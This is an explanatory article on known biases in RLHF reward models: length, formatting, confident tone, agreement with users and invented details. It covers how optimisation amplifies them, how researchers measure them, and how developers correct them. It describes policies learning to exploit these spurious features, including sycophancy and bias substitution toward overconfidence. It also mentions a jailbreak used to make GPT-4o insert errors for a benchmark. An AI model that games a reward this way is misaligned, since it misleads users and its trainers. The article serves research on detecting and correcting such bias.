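# Correcting known biases in reward models: opposing reward terms, statistical adjustment and debiased training data

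## Reward model biases and the three ways to correct them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person (or another AI model) preferred one response to another, then use its scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now often use that check as the reward in place of a reward model. Reward models matter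 most for tasks where nobody can write such a check, such as giving advice, explaining things and writing prose.

A reward model's score only approximates the quality it is supposed to measure. Reward models tend to score responses higher for length, tidy formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user, even when these add nothing. A property that raises the score without improving quality, all else being equal, is called a spurious feature. A language model trained to maximise the score will produce more of it.

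### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, a labeller picks one, and the dataset records the winner. To turn these choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a preference a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

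P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which shrinks as the winner's lead grows. The network is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a number (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023).

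This loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change it, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show which answer is better. The loss also has no term for quality, so it falls whenever the score predicts the label, whatever property of the answer the prediction is based on.

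### What developers do with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training. The developer draws N responses to a prompt from the language model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which training started:

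maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The two dominant algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, and raises the probability of answers that score above the estimate. GRPO drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of a group of answers to the same prompt, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

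If training could reach the exact optimum of this objective, the result would have a simple form:

optimised(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

For a prompt x, the formula multiplies each answer y's original probability by an exponential of its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Real training only approximates this, but the formula is the clearest guide to what a biased reward will do.

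A third use is in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward equals β times the logarithm of optimised(y | x) / reference(y | x). Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss lets developers train the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. In practice, developers often still use a reward model to label the pairs, so any bias in its scores also biases the labels. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), for example, sampled five answers to each prompt, scored them, and used the best and worst as the winning and losing answers.

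### Where the biases come from

Some reward model bias starts with human annotators, who look for shortcuts because checking facts is slow. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then compared the factual errors that crowdworkers marked with those the researchers found by reading carefully. The crowdworkers missed more errors when the tone was assertive. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public votes between chatbots, notes as a limitation of its data that some voters may not read both answers carefully, or may judge by length, tone or formatting.

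Longer answers also win more often. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site of the same kind, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. That gap alone does not prove a bias, since a longer answer may contain more information.

The evidence on agreement is more mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 preference pairs by 23 features, then fitted a logistic regression to the human choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer won, though no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also helped. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weak preference for agreement. The more agreeable of two answers was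 preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset of human choices, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a third dataset. Much of this margin came from cases where the user was right. The labelling set-up also made a large difference. When users made false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in the third dataset.

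Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to favor agreement even from data that rewards it for good reasons. If a dataset contains many users who are correct, responses that agree with them deserve high rewards, but the model may learn to associate agreement in general with reward. People's liking for flattery is therefore not a complete explanation of sycophancy. A bias toward length can arise in the same way, because a network can easily detect length, which sometimes predicts the label, whereas accuracy is hard to detect. Preference data cannot rule out these shortcuts, because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons.

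A reward model can learn a bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model showed almost no preference for lists, choosing the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, and these made up 0.14% of the data, the figure rose to 71.5%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models can also rely on a feature far more than people do.

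### How optimisation enlarges a small lean

A small bias in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model on preference data in which lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. After RLHF, roughly half of the model's answers were lists. In a summarisation task, where people had favoured slightly longer summaries, the model's summaries doubled in length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that answers to general questions grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) under PPO. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

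The formula for the optimised policy shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus δ to every answer with a list and is otherwise indifferent to lists. The odds of a list are then multiplied by exp(δ/β). Going from 8% to 50% takes a factor of 11.5. With β at 0.1, the value in Zhang and colleagues' DPO runs, a bonus of 0.24 is enough, and by the Bradley-Terry formula a bonus of that size corresponds to people choosing the list 56% of the time. With β at 0.04, as in Singhal and colleagues' standard PPO runs, 52% would do. Few people inspecting a dataset would worry about a 52 to 48 split. (This is an idealised calculation. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that reward models also extrapolate badly to answers unlike those in their training data.)

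A small bias can have an even larger effect in best-of-N, because selection depends only on how the candidates rank. If 8% of draws contain a list and all candidates are otherwise tied, the smallest bonus for lists makes a list win whenever one appears. With 16 draws, at least one list appears 74% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove in general that optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the reference policy's own answers. Under light optimisation, this condition holds when answers with the behaviour score higher on average. Under heavy optimisation, a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction of the effect. They tested this on prompts in which the user states a mistaken belief. Raising N in best-of-N increased agreement with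 the mistake where agreeing scored higher on average than correcting it, and reduced agreement where correcting scored higher.

### The known biases

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of the public rankings, and found that the familiar problems persist, along with two that nobody had described in reward models before (answer position and model style). These are the main biases, each with a case in which a biased reward model favours an answer that is no better than the alternative:

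- Length: asked about the benefits of exercise, a model names three in one short sentence, or the same three in a sentence several times as long. The long one scores higher.
- Formatting: the three benefits score higher as a numbered list than as a sentence. Bold text, emojis and links can have the same effect.
- Confident tone: "The answer is 42" scores above "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42", even when 42 is wrong.
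- Agreement: a model correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020 and the user objects. Apologising and switching to India scores above standing by the answer.
- Answer position: in a multiple-choice question, the same correct answer gets a higher score as option A than as option D.
- Model style: an answer worded the way one family of models tends to write, Qwen or Llama for instance, scores higher than an equally good answer worded differently.

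Bharadwaj and colleagues also document biases toward jargon and vague claims. Length bias can also run in the opposite direction. Some newer reward models, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, give correct answers lower scores for being long.

### Three remedies for a padded answer

Padding a good 100-word answer to 300 words without adding any information should not change its score. But a reward model might give the original 2.0 and the padded version 2.6, which amounts to predicting that people would choose the padded version 65% of the time.

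One remedy is an opposing reward term that penalizes every word. The corrected reward is r − λ × (words / 100), where the developer chooses λ. At λ = 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 for the short answer and 0.9 for the padded one, so both end at 1.7. At λ = 0.1 the padded answer still wins by 0.4, and at λ = 0.5 it loses by 0.4. The right λ is known here because the example fixes it in advance. An answer that needs all of its 300 words gets the same penalty as a padded answer of the same length.

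Statistical adjustment estimates the length penalty from data. The developer collects many scored answers, estimates how the score rises with length, and subtracts the part that length predicts. If the fitted line climbs by 0.3 per 100 words, the padded answer gets the same score as it would under a penalty with λ = 0.3. The fit can also be a curve, and the correction can take place inside the reward model. *ODIN* (2024), for example, trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning. A related approach, conditioning, lets length count only as far as the prompt calls for it, so 300 words can help an essay but not an answer to a request for a date. The weak point of adjustment is the estimate, because if the longer answers in the sample were better on average, part of what the developer subtracts is quality.

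The remaining remedy is to retrain the reward model on debiased pairs, in which length no longer predicts the label. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets so that the longer answer won about as often as the shorter one. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead wrote new pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature loses. In this case, that would mean adding a pair in which the padded answer loses to the original. Retraining addresses the source of the shortcut, but it requires new data and another training run, and it works only if the retrained model stops using length.

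A good correction removes the bias without removing quality or creating a new bias. Under-correction leaves padded answers scoring higher. Over-correction makes the reward penalise length when quality is equal, or discards useful information that length gave about quality. In bias substitution, correcting one feature leads the optimised model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to GRPO training and got the shorter answers they wanted, but the model also began to express more confidence while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell.

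## Measuring the bias

A quick check for length bias is to score a few thousand answers and see whether the longer ones score higher, but the result can have the wrong sign.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two prompts, one asking for a brief explanation and the other for an essay:

| Prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 50 words | 1.0 |
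| Explanation | 100 words | 0.8 |
| Essay | 400 words | 3.0 |
| Essay | 500 words | 2.8 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is 0.95, but on each prompt the shorter answer scores higher. The pooled correlation is positive only because the essay prompt has both longer answers and higher scores.

Optimisation doesn't respond to that difference between prompts. Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, so here it would select the 50-word explanation and the 400-word essay. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is also unaffected. Adding a constant b to every score on one prompt multiplies both each answer's term in the formula for the optimised policy and Z(x) by exp(b/β), so the factor cancels. In the example, the essay scores are the explanation scores plus 2. Subtracting 2 from the essay scores would leave the optimised policy unchanged but lower the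 pooled correlation from 0.95 to −0.20.

A correction based on the pooled figure can therefore make a reward model's bias worse. The best-fitting line through the four points rises by 0.5 per 100 words. Subtracting it brings the pooled correlation to zero but strengthens the model's existing preference for short answers. The shorter explanation's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.45, and the shorter essay's from 0.2 to 0.7.

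Lamparth and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-tested a published length adjustment that is fitted across all prompts. On answers to AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, the adjustment cut the average size of the pooled correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the correlations for the four newer models all ended up negative, and three were further from zero than before the adjustment.

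To get the within-prompt figure, a developer samples many answers to each prompt, correlates score with length separately for each prompt, and averages the results. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. Before any correction, the average size of the correlation was 0.10, about a third of the pooled figure.

This is the better number to start from, but it still mixes the effect of length with that of quality. Among 64 solutions to a maths problem, the long ones may score well because they show their working, or badly because they digress and reach the wrong answer. Separating the two effects requires changing the length while keeping the quality fixed.

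### Changing one feature at a time

A controlled rewrite changes one feature of an answer and leaves the rest alone, so any change in the score comes from that feature. Some features are easy to change this way. When Fein and colleagues added a hedge to correct answers, those answers outscored a plainly stated wrong answer less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. To test the effect of answer position, they only had to move the correct option between A, B, C and D.

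Length bias is harder to measure, because lengthening an answer adds content that a reader might reasonably like or dislike. Fein and colleagues got around this by using correctness as a reference point. They had a small Llama model attempt each of a set of school mathematics problems from GSM8K 100 times. For each problem, they took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). They then told the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length or more, adding explanation but keeping the final answer. These verbose solutions averaged 477 words.

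The test measures how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. Padding shouldn't make a right answer score below a wrong one, though people may differ on whether it makes a solution worse. An unbiased reward model would have the same accuracy both times.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change (points) |
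|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The old DeBERTa model shows the familiar bias in a pure form. When the answers are of similar length, it can't tell right from wrong at all, and its accuracy of 84% on the verbose answers comes from length alone. The four newer models have the opposite problem. The Allen AI model gives a wrong answer the higher score 19% of the time when the correct answer is concise, and 44% of the time when it is verbose. Fein and colleagues put the reversal down to the newer models' curated training data. (If the small Llama model sometimes garbled the working as it padded, the newer models would deserve part of their drop in accuracy, though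 a 25-point drop would take a lot of garbling.)

On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, the pooled correlation between length and reward was positive for all five models, at between 0.27 and 0.61. A developer relying on that figure would have added a length penalty to four models that already penalise verbosity too much. Even the within-prompt correlation on GSM8K was close to zero for those four, perhaps because ordinary solutions are rarely as long as 477 words. So a developer has to establish the direction of the bias before choosing a remedy. The same experiment was later used to build a correction inside the reward model.

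The direction can also depend on the kind of prompt. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) rewrote answers to add or remove seven formatting features and scored them with the Llama-based Skywork model. Across 512 varied prompts, the model favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. One weakness is that language models did the rewriting, and they may change other things along with the feature. The researchers therefore told them to make minimal edits and used three from different companies, reasoning that an effect seen with all three is less likely to be an artefact of one rewriter.

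A rewrite test also needs a human baseline, because a reward model that chooses each version about half the time can still be biased relative to people. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' choices between such versions with human choices. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it only 20.9% of the time. For length, the figures were 60.1% and 33.7%.

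Some features cannot be varied by rewriting an answer. To study model style, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. The largest, up to 0.37, were for text typical of one Qwen model, and these were positive for all five reward models. But the study pooled 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts, so differences between prompts may explain some of the correlation, as they do with length.

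### RM-Bench

Rewrite tests suit a developer studying one reward model, but a fixed test makes it easier to compare many. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built one, called *RM-Bench*, that sets style against correctness. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised the reward to 4.66.

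The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. In most of it, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which language model wrote each one. For factual questions, the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's training) to make GPT-4o insert errors, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled answers until they had one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety prompts, the right answer is to refuse if the request is really harmful and to help if it isn't.

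Each answer then appears in three styles. GPT-4o's own habit is a detailed answer with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. A second version has the formatting stripped out, and a third is a short summary. Pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
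| **Right: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right: detailed, formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

In the hard split, the wrong answer always has the richer style. The best model overall in 2024, an earlier Skywork model, had an accuracy of 89.0% on the easy split, 74.7% on the normal and 46.6% on the hard, which is worse than guessing. On hard mathematics problems its accuracy was 28.4%, so it gave the higher score to a wrong answer with better presentation about seven times in ten.

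Scores have risen a great deal since then. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports hard-split accuracy of 54.8% for the smallest model in its series, 86.5% for the Llama-based 8B model, and 93.5% for a variant of that 8B model. The variant scores 97.6% on the easy split, only about four points higher. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) still described the series as the state of the art on this measure.

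Hard accuracy alone can be misleading, so style bias is better measured by the signed gap between easy and hard accuracy, read alongside normal accuracy. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted the training data of a Gemma-based reward model, which raised its hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered its easy accuracy by 14.0. The gap narrowed from 45 points to 17, so the model relied less on style, but its overall accuracy stayed about the same, so it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The sign of the gap matters because a reward model can also be biased against richer style. SOLAR, a model in the 2024 comparison, showed this bias, scoring 57.5% on the easy split and 69.4% on the hard split.

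RM-Bench and the verbosity test also give conflicting results for the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model. It scores 91.9% on RM-Bench's easy split and 70.1% on the hard split, so it appears to favour long, formatted answers there, but it lost 14 points on the padded maths solutions. The results probably conflict because the two tests lengthen answers in different ways. RM-Bench's concise version is a summary, which may leave out useful working, and its longest version also adds formatting. Fein and colleagues padded solutions that were already complete. Since a reward model can respond differently to different kinds of length, developers should test the kind that their own language model tends to add.

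Liu and colleagues also checked whether RM-Bench scores predict the performance of language models trained against the reward models. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench, but it was based on only four reward models and was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Testing on a fixed set of answers also can't show what outputs a policy will produce once it starts optimising against the reward model.

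### Searching for unlisted biases

All of these tests need someone to name the feature first. Automated searches are meant to remove that requirement by having a language model propose features, which are then tested with rewrites.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy ran such a search on the Llama-based 8B Skywork model, which at the time led RewardBench 2. They needed only its scores, not its internals. They defined a bias as a feature that raises the reward on average while a strong language model acting as judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) prefers the version without it. The search went as follows:

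1. Generate prompts on 20 topics, sample answers from several language models, and score them with the reward model.
2. Show a language model the answers and their scores, and ask which features are more common in the high-scoring ones. The instructions don't mention bias, so that the model won't simply recite the known ones.
3. Rewrite answers with and without each proposed feature, and measure the change in reward and the judge's choice.
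4. Keep the features with the best combination of high reward and low approval from the judge, ask for variations on them, and repeat.

After checks on fresh prompts and a manual review, 17 candidates remained, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 passed strict significance tests both for raising the reward and for making responses less preferred by the judge. That is a decent yield for a search with no human hypotheses, but the other seven failed at least one test despite having passed several rounds of filtering.

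The strangest candidate was triple spacing between words, in answers to questions about the assistant's political opinions. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one sampled answer led to the proposal "contains minor spelling errors". Spelling errors and a variation with repeated words both lowered the reward, but the next variation, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91. Triple spacing raised the reward by 0.41, while the judge favoured triple-spaced answers only 3% of the time.

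This bias probably doesn't matter in practice. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a behaviour by about 60, so a policy that triple-spaces one answer in a billion would end up triple-spacing about 60 in a billion. Other biases are more worrying, such as a preference for invented details. On questions about plausible events that never happened, the search turned up a bias towards adding a quotation attributed to a named official. The researchers suspected a broader bias, so they tested answers that gave specific invented details about the event. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% predicted preference, but the judge chose the answers containing them only 16% of the time. Language models already invent details often enough for optimisation to amplify the behaviour.

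The search can miss some biases. When the researchers planted artificial biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure", the proposing model could find them even when the scores were very noisy. It did much worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the rewarded feature. If the samples never contain a feature, the search will find a bias toward it only if a variation happens to introduce it, as with the spacing.

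*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to compare two answers, knowing which scored higher, and suggest behaviours that might explain the gap. A suggestion passes if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer raises its reward and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers its reward. The researchers use the suggestions that pass to train the model further. After this training, the best version's suggestions still passed both tests only 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without such training. Plausible explanations of a reward model's scores are often wrong, so there is good reason to test them before accepting them.

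Using just 50 pairs of answers scored by an older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the method produced six suspected biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive phrasing, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty, such as adding "with roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast with nothing to support the figure. They are only suspected biases because the two-way test shows that a behaviour changes the reward, but not whether it also improves the answer. Repeating the user's constraints or stating a well-founded margin of error, for example, can be useful.

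OpenAI's ARGO method trains a model to write grading instructions, rewarding it when a language model that follows them makes the same choices as the reward model. The instructions then serve as a readable approximation of what the reward model rewards. *UNMASK* (2026) instead describes a method that searches the preference data itself for features that predict the label. On RewardBench 2, it found length and formatting without being told to look for them. In the subset that tests whether answers stay on topic, these features mostly predicted rejection. A reward model could therefore do well there just by penalising long, heavily formatted text, which is another reason not to treat a good benchmark score as proof that a reward model is free of length bias.

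The judge is the weakest part of the audit of the Skywork model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used it as a cheap substitute for people and expected that any capable judge would do. *BiasScope* (2026), which describes an automated search for biases in language-model judges, gives some reason to doubt this. On the paper's benchmark for exposing such biases, four of five strong models did no better than random guessing. If a judge shares a bias with the reward model, the audit will count the biased feature as a legitimate preference.

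## Deciding how much of the correlation is bias

If better answers tend to be longer, even a perfect reward model's scores will correlate with length among answers to the same prompt. A correction that forces this correlation to zero will then remove some of the reward for quality, so zero is usually the wrong target. A developer therefore needs to know how much of the measured correlation is bias.

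### How length and score become linked

One link runs through the prompt, as when requests for essays produce both longer answers and higher scores. The prompt is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two things rise together although neither affects the other. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes this link, though the prompt still determines what extra length is worth. (Some reward models therefore give length a different weight on each prompt.)

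Length and reward can also be correlated because added content makes an answer both longer and better. An answer that covers five side effects of a drug is longer and more useful than one that covers two, so a reward model that ignored word counts entirely would still score it higher. But longer answers can be worse. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models write longer, worse answers when they are unsure. In the GSM8K test described earlier, the wrong solutions were also slightly longer on average than the right ones.

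The remaining link runs directly from length to the score, independent of content. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw it as an arrow from length to the human label, because annotators sometimes prefer longer text for its own sake, and a reward model trained on their labels learns the same preference. Only this link is bias, but a within-prompt correlation also includes the link through content.

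### Evidence that longer answers contain more

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information the answer contains. They estimate information mass with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is given the prompt.

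They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions normally, concisely and in detail, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Detailed answers did best and concise ones worst. They then repeated each normal answer three times in a row, which added length but no information. The repeated answers lost to the originals more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, so the judge was evidently responding to more than word count.

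Entropy is a crude measure, since a surprising sentence may be useless. A GPT-4 judge may also have its own length bias. The human comparisons are better evidence. People preferred the detailed version to GPT-4's normal answer 61.6% of the time, but preferred the concise version to it only 10.8% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also scored the three kinds of answer with ten reward models. The average score rose from 1.16 for concise answers to 3.23 for normal ones and 4.09 for detailed ones, and all ten models ranked them in that order. People ranked the answers the same way, so at least part of the rise could be a correct response to content, although Hu and colleagues present it as length bias.

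The shape of the relationship fits that reading. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost in a straight line for short answers, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. Lamparth and colleagues put the flattening at roughly 100 tokens and note that diminishing returns of information would produce it. A bias with diminishing returns would also produce it, and a curve fitted to length alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

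Removing the whole correlation can make a reward model fail more often on some prompts. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues with two corrections, one that balanced the training data for length and one that gave the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Both weakened the correlation but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer answer.

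More information doesn't always make a better answer, though. Lamparth and colleagues also describe a model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a written grading rubric. On a seven-point scale, independent judges rated it 1.07 points higher than the original model for completeness, but lower for factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. That result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that not everything longer answers add should be counted as quality.

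### A worked example

Take many answers to one prompt, and express length L and quality q in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose quality rises by 0.5 for each unit of length, and the reward model adds a bias of 0.3 per unit:

q = 0.5L + e

r = q + 0.3L

Here e is the part of quality that length doesn't predict. The developer can see r and L but not q. Substituting the first line into the second gives r = 0.8L + e, so a regression of score on length has a slope of 0.8. Of this, 0.5 comes from quality and 0.3 from bias. The table shows what happens when the developer penalizes each unit of length by different amounts.

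| Charge | Corrected reward | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | q + 0.3L | 0.975 |
| 0.1 | q + 0.2L | 0.988 |
| 0.3 | q | 1 |
| 0.8 (the full slope) | q − 0.5L | 0.866 |

In this example, a penalty of 0.3 recovers quality exactly, and a penalty of 0.1 under-corrects. Subtracting the full slope over-corrects so much that the reward tracks quality less well than the raw score does. Any penalty up to about 0.53 improves on the raw score, and a larger one is worse than no correction.

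These correlations also indicate how much optimisation can improve quality. If L and e follow normal distributions and training reaches the exact optimum, the gain in quality at a given KL distance from the reference policy is proportional to the correlation between reward and quality. The gain is 2.5% below the maximum with the original bias and 13% below it with full adjustment. A perfect reward would have a correlation of 0.5 with length, so optimising it would make answers longer, as it should when longer answers are better.

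Now suppose that longer answers are slightly worse, with q = −0.2L + e, and the bias is still 0.3. The score becomes r = 0.1L + e, so the regression slope is only 0.1. Subtracting 0.1L gives q + 0.2L, so full adjustment under-corrects and leaves two-thirds of the bias.

If the quality slope is −0.3, score and length don't correlate, although the bias is as large as before. At −0.4 the fitted slope turns negative, so full adjustment adds a bonus for length to a reward model that already favours it. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that a reward model is unbiased.

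### When extra words stop helping

Quality can't keep rising with length forever. Suppose each 100 words adds 0.5 to quality up to 300 words and nothing after that, while the bias adds 0.3 per 100 words at every length. The score rises by 0.8 per 100 words up to 300 words and by 0.3 per 100 words after that. Lengthening an answer from 300 to 600 words therefore raises its score by 0.9 without improving its quality. Optimisation pushes answers into this range, even if the reference policy seldom writes anything so long, because the reward keeps rising there.

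The result of full adjustment now depends on which answers the developer samples:

- If all the answers are under 300 words, the fitted slope is 0.8 per 100 words. After the subtraction, the score no longer rises with length where length brings useful content, and it falls by 0.5 per 100 words beyond 300.
- If the answers are spread evenly from 0 to 600 words, the slope is 0.55. The corrected score peaks at 300 words, as it should, but it undervalues length by 0.25 per 100 words throughout.
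- If all the answers are over 300 words, the slope is 0.3, which is exactly the bias.

Fitting a curve instead of a line would remove 0.8 from the reward per 100 words below 300 words and 0.3 per 100 words above that. This correction would be right for long answers but wrong for short ones.

Zhao and colleagues object to linear penalties because the relationship they measured is curved. The objection is sound if the bias itself levels off as answers get longer, since a constant penalty would then be too harsh on long answers. But in this example the score curve bends only because quality does, so a constant penalty of 0.3 per 100 words is the right correction. We can't tell which case applies from the bend in the score alone.

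### A penalty and an adjustment are the same subtraction

A length penalty and a linear adjustment both subtract a multiple of L. If the developer's chosen λ equals the fitted slope, both give the same corrected reward, and therefore the same best-of-N choices and optimised policies. Lamparth and colleagues describe the length penalty in their GRPO experiment as an adjustment with a fixed coefficient instead of an estimated one.

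The worked example generalises. Let α be the true slope of quality on length and δ the bias. The regression finds α + δ, and subtracting it leaves

r − (α + δ)L = q − αL

Full adjustment therefore errs by exactly α. It over-corrects when longer answers are better, under-corrects when they are worse, and is right only when quality doesn't vary with length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that, across all pairs of, say, a 100-word and a 300-word answer, the average difference in true reward is zero. That is hard to reconcile with the human comparisons, in which people preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to its concise ones, unless that preference was itself mostly bias.

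A fixed penalty doesn't need that assumption, but the developer has to find the right size for it some other way. Huang and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 per character, or roughly 0.6 per 100 English words. A single number is unlikely to suit every reward model, since their biases and score scales differ.

A result from econometrics, the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, shows what a better estimate would need. In a regression with several predictors, the coefficient on length can be found in two steps. First remove from both score and length everything that the other predictors explain. Then regress what is left of the score on what is left of length. If the other predictor is the prompt, this means subtracting each prompt's average length and average score, which gives the within-prompt slope. If quality is included as well, the coefficient on length is δ, the bias alone. In the worked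 example, regressing r on both L and q gives length a coefficient of 0.3. (A developer can include other features too, such as confidence, though how these change under optimisation also depends on the reference policy.)

### Full adjustment on a public benchmark

Length-controlled win rates apply the same kind of adjustment to evaluation. On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is how often the judge prefers the model's answers. Length easily sways the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, and its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%.

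Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. The length difference passes through a tanh function, which levels off, so each additional word counts for less. Setting the length term to zero then estimates the win rate if both sets of answers were equally long. With this adjustment, the range shrank to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjustment therefore seems to do more good than harm for ranking models, though Arena voters may have a length bias too.

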